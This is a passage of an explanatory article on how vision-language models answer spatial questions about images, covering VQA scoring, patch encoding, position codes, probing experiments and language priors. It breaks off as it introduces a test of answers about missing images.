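# Visual question answering and spatial reasoning in vision-language models

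## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in words about an image. The question can be anything a person might ask about the image, such as what colour the car is, how many people are waiting, or whether the cup is to the left of the plate. Today's VQA systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. VLMs learned to name the objects in an image fairly early. Describing where the objects are has been harder, partly because of how a model takes in an image and partly because some questions have more than one correct answer.

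### The task and its scoring rule

Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its present form and its first large dataset. In an expanded version of the paper, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) describe how they collected the data. Online workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. They were told to write questions that would stump an imaginary smart robot but that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase.

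People often disagree about the right word, so the scoring rule gives partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of annotators, out of ten, who gave exactly that answer. Suppose the question is "What is to the left of the plate?" and six annotators write "cup", two "mug", one "glass" and one "coffee". The answer "cup" scores min(6/3, 1) = 1, "mug" scores 2/3, "glass" scores 1/3, and "fork" scores 0.

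In practice, the team averaged a model's score over the ten ways of leaving one annotator out, because a human answer can only be compared with the other nine. This changes the scores slightly. For "mug", eight of the ten groups contain both annotators who gave that answer (2/3 each) and two contain only one of them (1/3 each), so the average is 0.6. Under this version, an answer needs four matching annotators to get full marks.

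The match has to be exact, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures of word similarity because these often group together words such as "left" and "right", which a spatial test needs to distinguish. Under exact matching, a sensible synonym can score zero. People who could see the image scored 83.30% by this rule, so 100% was not a realistic target.

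Many later tests offer a fixed set of options instead of an open answer. The first number to check on these tests is the chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. But a program can score well above chance without using the image or the question. One that always answered "yes" scored 70.81% on the yes/no questions of the VQA dataset, because "yes" is the more common answer and an answer gets full credit if just a few annotators gave it.

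### From pixels to an answer

In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder that turns an image into a sequence of vectors, a language model that produces the text, and a mechanism that joins the two. In many designs this mechanism is a small network called the connector. The makers of the leading commercial models publish little about their internals, so researchers can describe in detail only the designs of models with downloadable weights, such as LLaVA, InternVL, Gemma and Qwen-VL.

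InternVL's standard input is an image of 448 by 448 pixels. The model cuts it into square patches 14 pixels on a side, making a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned projection turns each patch's numbers into one vector.

The vision encoder then works on all 1,024 vectors together. In each of its layers, every patch's vector takes in a weighted mix of the others, so a vector that began as a description of some white pixels can come to reflect that they belong to a cup. The encoder also attaches a position code to each patch, which records its row and column. Without that code it would process a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lay, as Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*

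The connector then compresses each two by two block of neighbouring vectors into a single vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The usual method, described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), is to join the four vectors end to end and pass them through a two-layer network. This reduces the 32 by 32 grid to 16 by 16, so the image becomes 256 visual tokens, each representing a region of 28 by 28 pixels. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on InternVL 2.5, gives the same count. Merging neighbours this way preserves the local layout, according to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

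The visual tokens enter the language model's input together with the tokens of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL they sit there like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the question and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

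$$p(a_1,\dots,a_k \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},\, v,\, q)$$

The answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" may be a single token, chosen according to whether "yes" or "no" has the higher probability. No step in this process explicitly compares the horizontal positions of the cup and the plate, so any comparison would have to happen in the learned weights.

Designs differ mainly in how much of the image each token covers. The figures below come from *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) for Gemma 3, and *ResVision* (2026) for Qwen3.8.

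| Model | Input in pixels | Patches | Visual tokens | Pixels per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 28 × 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 64 × 64 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| Qwen3.8 | variable | 16-pixel patches | about 625 for 800 × 800 | 32 × 32 |

Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 both end up with 16 by 16 regions, although Gemma 3 starts from four times as many pixels. For larger pictures, InternVL can cut the image into several tiles and add a shrunken copy of the whole for context, while the Qwen models produce more tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a second route for visual information, in which vectors from several layers of the encoder go directly into corresponding layers of the language model.

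Token size affects how well a model reads fine detail. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark team gave the model a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes spanned two visual tokens and the model counted three stripes. After a fourfold enlargement, they spanned eight tokens and the model counted four, though the enlargement added no information. The team also tried to reconstruct striped patterns from Qwen3.8's final visual tokens with a simple linear decoder. The decoder recovered at least half of the variance only when the pattern repeated at intervals of at least about 42 pixels, which is wider than the 32 pixels a token spans.

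More tokens don't fix every error. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 26 InternVL and Qwen models, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on images from 224 pixels to 8K. They tracked each question separately for each model series. In 30.7% of these pairs of question and model series, average accuracy stayed below 20% over the range of model and image sizes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the share is probably smaller for the best models of late 2026.

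A few designs drop the vision encoder and feed the projected patches directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched pairs of models with and without an encoder. The models without one needed more computation to reach the same quality on image data, but the gap narrowed with scale. The team extrapolated that they would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses in pretraining. That figure is an average across kinds of material, and the predicted crossover takes much more computation for captions, printed text and computer screens, which depend most on perception.

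### What the training rewards

Most vision encoders begin with contrastive pretraining, which teaches them to match images to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations. With their batch size of 32,768, each image's caption is compared with 32,767 others. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced SigLIP, which instead classifies each image-caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch.

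Both methods reward a model for picking out an image's true caption from a more or less random sample of others. If the picture shows a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are nearly always enough to identify the caption, because the batch is unlikely to also contain "the grass is eating the horse". Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this by scrambling the words of captions and, in separate runs, the regions of images. Most models still matched captions to images almost as well. When the team made CLIP choose between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog", it got 56% of the spatial relations right, where chance is 50%. They explained that contrastive training does little to reward learning how objects are arranged.

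They also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Their examples included captions with the words in the wrong order, which the model had to learn to reject, and its scores on relations and word order rose. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, later tested the fine-tuned model on left/right pairs chosen so that neither direction was more common. It scored 50.26%, about what guessing would give, so the fine-tuning had not taught it to tell left from right. The original CLIP scored 49.64%, and SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, scored 49.95%.

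It would be natural to conclude that the encoder throws direction away, but Li and colleagues found that it doesn't. The fault lies at least partly in the way the matching score is computed. Suppose a score depends on the distance between the cup's patches and the plate's. The distance from cup to plate equals the distance from plate to cup, so the score comes out the same for "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup", however good the features are. Li and colleagues instead matched the words of the caption to patches, took the centre of the patches for each object, and computed

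$$D = e \cdot (c_s - c_o)$$

where $c_s$ and $c_o$ are the centres of the caption's subject and object and $e$ is a unit vector pointing in the direction that the caption states. A positive $D$ supports the caption. This required no further training, and it recovered direction from encoders whose own scores were at chance. For VLMs that is encouraging, since the connector receives the patch vectors and not the matching score. The encoder also keeps learning: the developers of Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, went on to train encoder, connector and language model together on question answering.

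A model's vectors can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often test whether information is present with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an easily readable form. The AllSpark team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip that covered ten visual tokens. A linear probe read the number of shapes from those tokens with 100% accuracy. Using the same tokens, the language model was right 93.3% to 100% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 26.7% when there were ten of each, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. The probe had an easier task because it only had to distinguish the seven counts in the experiment, but a gap this large means the encoder had not lost the count.

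### Kinds of spatial question

Zhao and colleagues found that the skill a question required explained 36.67% of the variation in the error that remained after scaling, while the type of scene explained 7.84%. This is a good reason to sort spatial questions by the skills they require rather than by what the picture shows. Five skills cover most spatial questions.

- Relations in the image plane, such as left and right or above and below. The answer follows from the rows and columns that two objects occupy. "On" and "under" are close relatives, but a cup on a table also rests on it, and Cui and colleagues analyse such support relations separately.
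- Depth and occlusion: which object is nearer, or which one partly hides another. A photograph contains no direct record of distance, so a model has to rely on cues. One is that things higher in the picture tend to be farther away, which works for cars on a road and fails for a lamp hanging close to the camera.
- Distances and sizes, as in "How far is the chair from the door?" A room and a perfect scale model of it can produce the same photograph. A figure in metres therefore requires an object of known size or some knowledge of the camera.
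- Relations from another standpoint, such as what lies on the driver's left. The model must first work out which way the driver faces and then convert the layout.
- Scenes pieced together from several views. Here the model has to recognise the same sofa in two photographs, infer how the camera moved between them, and place everything in one layout. The two objects in the question may never appear in the same picture.

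Practical questions combine several spatial problems. For example, "Can the robot reach the mug behind the kettle?" involves occlusion, distance and a viewpoint that may differ from the camera's.

### Frames of reference

The answer to a spatial question can depend on the frame of reference, the standpoint from which left, right, front and behind are defined. For example, a photograph might show a man on the left, facing the camera, and a woman on the right. The question "Is the woman to the left of the man?" then has two correct answers. The answer is no from the camera's standpoint and yes from the man's, because his left hand is towards the right side of the picture.

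The conversion is easy to get wrong. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) uses such a scene and gives two sample answers from the man's point of view. One places the woman to his right and the other to his back left, but only the left side fits the geometry of the scene.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from linguistics between three frames of reference for describing where an object is. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south, an intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front and back, and a relative frame uses a viewer's position. Their main example is a ball near a car, with a woman looking on. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right from the car's own. English speakers who don't specify a viewpoint usually mean the camera's.

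When an object has no front of its own, languages differ on which side counts as the front, even from a fixed viewpoint. In English, "in front of the blue ball" normally means on the side nearer the speaker. The Hausa convention gives the ball the same forward direction as the speaker, so its front is the far side. The Tamil convention rotates the speaker's frame by 180 degrees, which puts the front on the near side but swaps left and right.

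The boundaries between spatial relations are also loose. Lee and colleagues accept a relation anywhere within 90 degrees of its central direction, so an object diagonally ahead to the left counts as both "in front" and "to the left". They acknowledge that people draw these regions differently. A test that doesn't specify the frame of reference but marks only one answer as correct may measure agreement with English convention as much as spatial skill.

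### Correct answers that do not depend on the image

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the picture. Most fire hydrants in American photographs are red, and the sky is usually above the road, so a model that has read enough text can answer questions about them without using the image. In the 2015 study, people who never saw the image scored 40.81% on the VQA questions. Researchers later built a balanced second version of the dataset to make such guessing less successful.

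Li and colleagues measured the effect by pairing each caption with an unrelated image. On a test in which the wrong caption swaps who does what to whom, Qwen3.6 scored 93.99% with the correct images and 88.41% with unrelated ones, so the correct images added less than six points. The balanced left/right pairs give better evidence that the model uses the image. Its score on them was lower, at 74.76%, but it fell to 49.29%, which is chance, when the images were unrelated.

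## How position in the image reaches the answer

When a VLM does use the image to tell left from right, it can get the direction from several sources. One is the content of the patches, since a dog that faces left faces right in a mirror image. Another is the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch. The language model also numbers the visual tokens row by row as they arrive, and could work out left and right from those numbers or from the token order itself. Flipping an image changes all of these together, so comparing a picture with its mirror image can't show which source a model relies on. Cui and colleagues changed one source at a time while leaving every pixel in place.

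### Mirroring the position code

Their main edit renumbers the columns inside the vision encoder. On a grid of $W$ columns, counted from 0, a patch in column $w$ gets the code that belongs to column

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

When the position codes are flipped left to right in a grid of 32 columns, numbered from 0, a patch in column 5 gets the code for column 26. The pixels of a cup on the left don't change, but the encoder processes its patches as if they were on the right. If the model then gives the same answer as it does when the image itself is flipped, the position codes alone are enough to determine whether it answers "left" or "right".

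The team ran this on 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Each of these questions has two options.

| Model | Same answer as for the flipped image, no edit | Same, with the encoder's code mirrored | Correct answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | Correct answers changed by mirroring the language model's numbering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
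| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |

The last two columns cover only the questions a model got right on both the original and the flipped image, because its answers to those questions clearly follow the layout. When the encoder's code was intact, mirroring the language model's numbering changed at most 2.8% of these answers in any model the team tried.

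In the reverse test, the team flipped the pixels but let each piece of content keep the code it had before the flip. The answer then moved away from the flipped-image answer on 76.0% to 91.4% of the questions, so it mostly followed the codes. When the team removed the column information from the encoder, left-right accuracy fell to chance (48.0% to 50.1%), while up-down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points.

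Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder has 32 layers. In 28 of them, a patch exchanges information only with patches in the same small window, and in the other four, with patches across the whole image. Mirroring the position code in those four layers flipped 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the 28 windowed layers flipped 6.7%. The encoder's last layer alone accounted for 72.5%.

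The near-zero result on the language side is weak evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit was so small that it could hardly have had an effect. These models mark a token's position by rotating its vectors through an angle, and mirroring the column numbers in Qwen2.5-VL changes those angles by at most 0.0062 radians for a typical image. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average, but it changed only 2.5% of the answers. Reversing the left-to-right order of the tokens themselves changed at most 2.9% of left-right answers in any of the three model series. In Qwen2.5-VL, reversing the order of the rows, which has no bearing on left and right, changed slightly more, 3.7% to 4.4%.

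The language model can, however, use the numbering or the order in other circumstances. After the team removed the column information from InternVL3-2B's encoder, only 44 answers were still right both ways, and mirroring the language model's numbering flipped 20.5% of those. In another test, the team cut each image into two tiles and left out the usual overview copy. Swapping the tiles then lowered InternVL3-2B's left-right accuracy from 66.7% to 63.0%.

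### How much of the effect is just disturbance?

With only two options, any change produces the opposite answer. A model that was merely confused by the edit would therefore sometimes answer as if the image were flipped. Cui and colleagues checked this by rearranging the column codes in ways that don't mirror the image. Shifting every code by half the width of the image flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers that had been right both ways. Random shuffles that kept the two objects in their original left-to-right order still flipped 16.6% to 43.5%.

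Direction does affect the answer. Random shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it. The team couldn't tell whether the models follow the order of the objects or only which half of the image the first object lands in.

A second benchmark, What'sUp, gives a clearer result because its photographs of household objects come with four options, left, right, on and under. If an edit only makes a model pick at random among the other three options, about a third of the changed answers should be the exact opposite of the original. In the Qwen models, the opposite relation made up 72% to 91% of the changed answers after the mirror edit, compared with 3% to 39%, mostly below a third, after random shuffles. The difference was less clear in InternVL3-2B, with 96% after the mirror edit and 40% to 84% after random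 shuffles.

Some side effects also look like real mirroring. Asked to draw a box around an object such as the dog on the left, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew the box for the flipped image in 57.3% of cases with the mirrored code, compared with 3.8% without the edit. About a third of its attempts to read a printed word began with the word's last letters in reverse. But the edit also simply made the models worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read no word correctly, and the two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 15.6 and 18.3 points on counting questions, where a mirror image shouldn't matter.

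So for left and right, the encoder's position code is the main source of direction in these models, though the 84% to 93% in the table overstates how cleanly it works. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can run this edit on the leading commercial models. The result is weaker for up and down. Mirroring the row codes changed between 51% and 70% of the up-down answers on CV-Bench, where random answering between the two options would change 50%. This may be partly because models often answer such questions from expectation.

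The models still get left and right wrong, even though the code carries direction this well. To find out why, the team took the questions that three of the models had failed and swapped the two objects in each. A model that says the cup is to the left of the plate should, when asked about the plate, say that it is to the right of the cup. In 64% to 93% of the errors on left-right and up-down questions, the models gave the same relation both times.

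This could mean that the model encodes the relation but not which object it applies to, that it fails to locate one of the objects, or that it answers with the half of the picture the cup is in, regardless of the plate. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations, but in all three the error occurs after the position code has taken effect.

### From the visual tokens to the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, traced direction through the language model itself. They asked ten open VLMs which quarter of the image an object was in, with four lettered options. For each quarter, they averaged the model's internal vectors at the word that names the object. The difference between two of these averages gives a direction that stands for, say, "top right instead of bottom left". They then added this difference to the vector $h$ in one layer at a time:

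$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}})$$

Here $C_{\text{target}}$ and $C_{\text{source}}$ are the two averages. The scale $\alpha$ was 5, so the push was several times the natural difference. If the model's preferred letter changes to the target more often than it does after a random push of the same size, the direction influences the answer at that layer.

The push had almost no effect in the early layers, although the vectors there already differ between quarters of the image. It took effect in the middle layers. The share of answers that moved to the target was 15.6 percentage points higher than with a random push at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 32.5 points higher at layer 12 of Janus-Pro-7B. In several models, the token position that matters then shifts from the object's word to the last token before the answer.

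The wording of the prompt changes this path. After the instruction "Let's think step by step", pushing at the object's word had almost no effect on the chosen letter in eight of the ten models. When the prompt told the model to describe where it saw the object, the push worked in all ten. The signal is still present under the step-by-step prompt. In InternVL3-8B, the push flipped no answers under that prompt but still raised the target letter's score.

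With the prompt to describe the object's place, Janus-Pro-7B showed the largest effect on the next letter, 40.3 points. But when Wang and Xu let it write out a full reply, the same kind of push left its accuracy unchanged. These measurements therefore don't always show whether a direction affects the answer a user would read.

Together with the position-code experiment, this suggests that the encoder's position code shapes the visual tokens, and that the middle layers of the language model then carry the direction to the answer. Cui and colleagues propose this chain but note that they haven't tested it from end to end.

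### The case against the encoder

Researchers disagree about where along this path spatial information gets lost. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an influential case that the encoder loses it. They searched for pairs of clearly different images that CLIP represents as almost the same. To judge the difference, they used DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. A pair qualified if the similarity between its CLIP vectors was above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, and the similarity between its DINOv2 vectors was below 0.6.

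The team used 150 such pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, for a benchmark called MMVP. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini were the only 2023 models tested that did better than guessing.

Tong and colleagues then linked these failures to the encoder. They sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that two VLMs built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. They also changed the encoder features given to LLaVA, which scored 5.5% on MMVP with CLIP alone and 18.7% with a mixture of three quarters DINOv2, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving the tokens of both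 encoders gave 16.7% without that loss. The stronger LLaVA-1.5 gained less, rising from 24.7% to 28.0%.

The change of encoder is better evidence than the correlation, because the team kept the training procedure the same. But it shows only that the language model could make better use of DINOv2's features. CLIP's features might still contain the answer in a form that the language model couldn't use. The choice of pairs has a similar weakness. The team selected them by comparing CLIP vectors that each summarise a whole picture, and two pictures with nearly identical summaries can still differ in the patch vectors that a VLM receives.

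LLaVA's 5.5% could mean that the model can't detect the difference between the two pictures, or that it detects the difference but doesn't use it. In either case, a model that gives the same answer to both pictures gets exactly one right and scores zero for the pair.

### The case against the readout

The opposing view is that the encoder passes the information on and the language model fails to turn it into the right words. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested this with questions about simple drawings, such as whether two circles overlap. Linear probes on the vectors that go into the language model were right at least 99.58% of the time on two tasks that the VLMs often got wrong. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports the same pattern for the slant of textured surfaces in four VLMs. In the one it examines most closely, the raw patches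 contained almost no readable information about slant, so the encoder's layers must build up that information, which the language model then fails to use.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues made the general argument in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). On visual tasks such as matching a point on one object to the same point on another, they got better answers by comparing the model's visual vectors directly than by asking the model, and they attributed the gap to the language model. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Shahgir, Chen and colleagues used the same method to look for the cause. They showed models a marked point in one picture and had them pick the matching point from four in another. Some points have an everyday name, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet, do not. Another version of the task used whole shapes, either common ones such as stars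 or random squiggles.

Qwen3-VL-8B's results show the pattern. Guessing gives 25%.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparing the visual vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

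When the model has a word for something, its answers are nearly as accurate as a direct comparison of its own vectors. Its answers are much less accurate than that comparison when it has no word. Written reasoning makes the answers about squiggles even worse, because the model invents descriptions and reasons from them. The last column uses the best layer for each test, which slightly inflates its scores, but not by enough to explain the 29-point gap for squiggles.

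Two training experiments support this account. Shahgir and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B to name each squiggle. The accuracy of its direct answers on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with meaningless six-character names and to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects. They also trained a separate copy to compare squiggles directly, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. It reached 98.7% on new squiggles and 90.5% on moderately complex mazes, a kind of shape it wasn't trained on. Without that training, it was near chance on both. The model could therefore learn to compare shapes without naming them, but its usual training hadn't taught it to.

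### Sophon: geometry without objects

This dispute is hard to settle with photographs, because a model can often guess an object's position from what the object is. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) replaces the objects with a set of blue points and a set of red points on a plain grid. The red set is a shifted, rotated or resized copy of the blue set. The grid is a line, an ordinary x-y plane, or a polar plane, where a point's position is given by its distance from the centre and its angle.

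There are four kinds of question: whether the two sets line up, which way the red points should move, which of two pictures shows the better match, and how large the change is, as a number. The main scores come from the first three, where chance is normally 50%.

The open models clustered between 47% and 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. All three now have successors. Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight question groups, and 71% on the eighth, which asked them to name directions in the polar plane.

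Some of the open models do well on spatial questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% and 93.6% on two such tests, yet it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 of one set of rotation questions. A larger version with 32 billion parameters still reached only 54.7%. Commercial models can have the same problem. Grok 4.20 gave the same answer almost every time on most kinds of question and scored 49.8%.

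The team then looked for where the information is lost. Linear probes on five different vision encoders recovered the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy. Probes on the language model, at the position where it produces the answer, distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy, and this held in every layer up to the last. When the team gave LLaVA-NeXT the coordinates of the points as text instead of a picture, its accuracy on which way to move along the line rose from 41% to 85%. The model could do the comparison, and the information from the image was available, but the model didn't apply the comparison to it.

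When a model answered incorrectly, the correct word was typically its second choice out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It had narrowed the answer down to, say, "left" and "right" and then chosen between them at random. Gazak and colleagues call this a routing bottleneck, meaning that the spatial signal exists but doesn't reach the point where it could decide the answer.

### Which layers have to change

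The team fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 Sophon examples to find where in the model a repair would have to happen. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so they could choose which layers to adapt.

Training only the last five layers of the language model, which turn its internal state into words, achieved between −3% and 17% of the gain from training the whole language model. Training only the earlier layers achieved 96% to 102% of that gain in three of the four models, which reached 82.5%, 84.2% and 86.1%. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, training only the earlier layers reached 70.8%, compared with 64.6% for training the whole language model. Training the vision encoder alone produced little or no gain.

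They confirmed this by taking trained models with additions in both the encoder and the language model and deleting one addition at a time. Removing the encoder's addition changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Removing the one in the earlier layers of the language model lowered every model's accuracy back to between 52% and 55%. Linear probes on the encoder gave almost the same results before and after training, so training hadn't improved the models' vision.

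The last five layers could therefore already express the answer once the earlier ones supplied it in a suitable form. The team compared the direction in the model's internal space along which their probe separated left from right with the direction that makes the model favour the word "left" over "right". The two were 81 to 88 degrees apart, and unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, so the signal the probe found has almost no direct effect on the choice of word. The angle stayed about the same after successful training, which means that training didn't simply turn the signal towards the word and that the later layers must do some of the conversion from signal to word.

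### Is only the routing missing?

If the models only needed a connection between what they see and what they say, making that connection for one kind of grid should help with another. The team tested this by training on one grid and testing on the others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training examples | Tested on x-y plane | Tested on a line | Tested on polar plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
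| None | 55.4% | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| All three grids | 88.0% | 79.5% | 62.0% |
| x-y plane only | 93.0% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Polar plane only | 77.6% | 72.8% | 67.3% |

Training on the x-y plane did not improve overall accuracy on the polar plane. On polar questions that asked for a direction, accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because the model answered with x-y directions such as "left". Training on the polar plane did help with the x-y plane. Two other models improved somewhat more on the polar plane after x-y training, by 8.5 and 13.1 points.

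The repair also depended on appearance. In new colours, accuracy fell by 11 to 30 points. When red and blue swapped roles, it fell by 17 to 26 points in three of the four models, although the geometry was unchanged.

Rotation is a bigger problem for the claim. The probes read shifts and changes of size from the encoders with 97% to 100% accuracy but rotation with only 57% to 78%, so the overall figure of 83% to 85% overstates how well they read rotation. After training on 1,000 rotation examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored only 51%. Some of the rotation information may be missing from the encoders, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Gazak and colleagues say they have no complete explanation.

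The later stages also contribute to errors. When Opus 4.6 described the picture before answering, its final answer contradicted the description in 56% of rotation cases and 4% of shift cases. Giving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the coordinates as text raised its accuracy from 56% to 95.8% when it was asked whether rotated sets lined up.

The word "routing" also understates the repair, which required changing 23 of the 28 layers in two of the models and 27 of the 32 in the others. Training those layers may well have built a new way of converting a particular pattern of dots into particular words. That would explain why the skill weakened when the grid or colours changed. If so, the encoder supplies enough information about shifts and sizes, but the language model must learn to use it separately for different kinds of picture and question.

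### What a probe can show

A more basic objection to much of the case against the readout is that a probe can find information the model cannot use. The probes in Sophon learned from labelled Sophon images, but the untrained models did not. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) repeats a warning from Hewitt and Liang (2019) that probe results need a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels. If it also succeeds with those labels, its accuracy is evidence about the probe rather than the model.

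Failed probes can mislead as well. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes tests on 14 vision encoders in which each probe was also retrained 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure chance performance. Some of the probes trained on the real answers barely beat chance. But the probes used the average of all patches in a view, which discards most of the information about where things are, so the paper doesn't conclude that the encoders lack that information.

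This objection applies to some studies more than others. In Wang and Xu's early layers, the vectors differ by quarter of the image, but pushing them further apart changes nothing, so the concern is real. The comparison in *VLMs Need Words* is less open to it because it only measures which visual vectors are most alike and needs no training on the task. Sophon's probes alone would prove little, but in its training experiments the models answered correctly after 1,000 examples while the encoder stayed practically the same. For shifts and changes of size, this rules out the possibility that the encoder had discarded the necessary information.

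Cui and colleagues found a comparable result for ordinary images. They studied SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial tasks, which answers the left-right and up-down questions in CV-Bench better than the original. When they combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder, the hybrid kept the whole improvement, so the improvement came from the language model. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model scored 4.1 points below the original model, though some of that drop may come from joining two parts that hadn't trained together. This evidence comes from a single model.

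## Answering from the question instead of the image

The language model turns visual information into words, but it also adds expectations from its training that can determine the answer before the image has any influence. Researchers call these expectations, which come from the question and training alone, the language prior.

### Guessable questions in the first dataset

A program could answer many questions in the original VQA dataset without using the image, by giving the most common answer to similarly worded questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often one fixed answer was right for questions that began with the same words.

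| Question begins | Fixed answer | How often it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a clock" | yes | 98% |
| "Do you see a" | yes | 87% |
| "Is the man standing" | no | 69% |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 41% |
| "How many" | 2 | 39% |

This is partly because workers wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

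Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately, because if they had balanced them only over the whole dataset, a program could still have learned that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes". They showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. A program that can't see the pictures must give the same answer for both, so it normally gets one of them wrong. The balancing was incomplete, though. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions (few photographs show bananas that aren't yellow, for example), and for about 9% the most common answer for the new picture was the same as the original.

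The winning model of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 60.36% on the original data and 54.22% on the balanced data. A program that read only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Retraining both on a balanced set the size of the original raised the winner to 56.08% but left the question-only program almost unchanged at 41.47%. The winner's lead grew from 12.2 points on the original data to 14.6 after retraining, though the question-only program still got about three quarters of the winner's score.

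### Descriptions of images that nobody provided

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested what recent models do when the image is missing. Their test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions about images that are not supplied, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. The models were given no hint that anything was missing. The team calls an answer a mirage if it describes an image that nobody provided and shows no sign of doubt.

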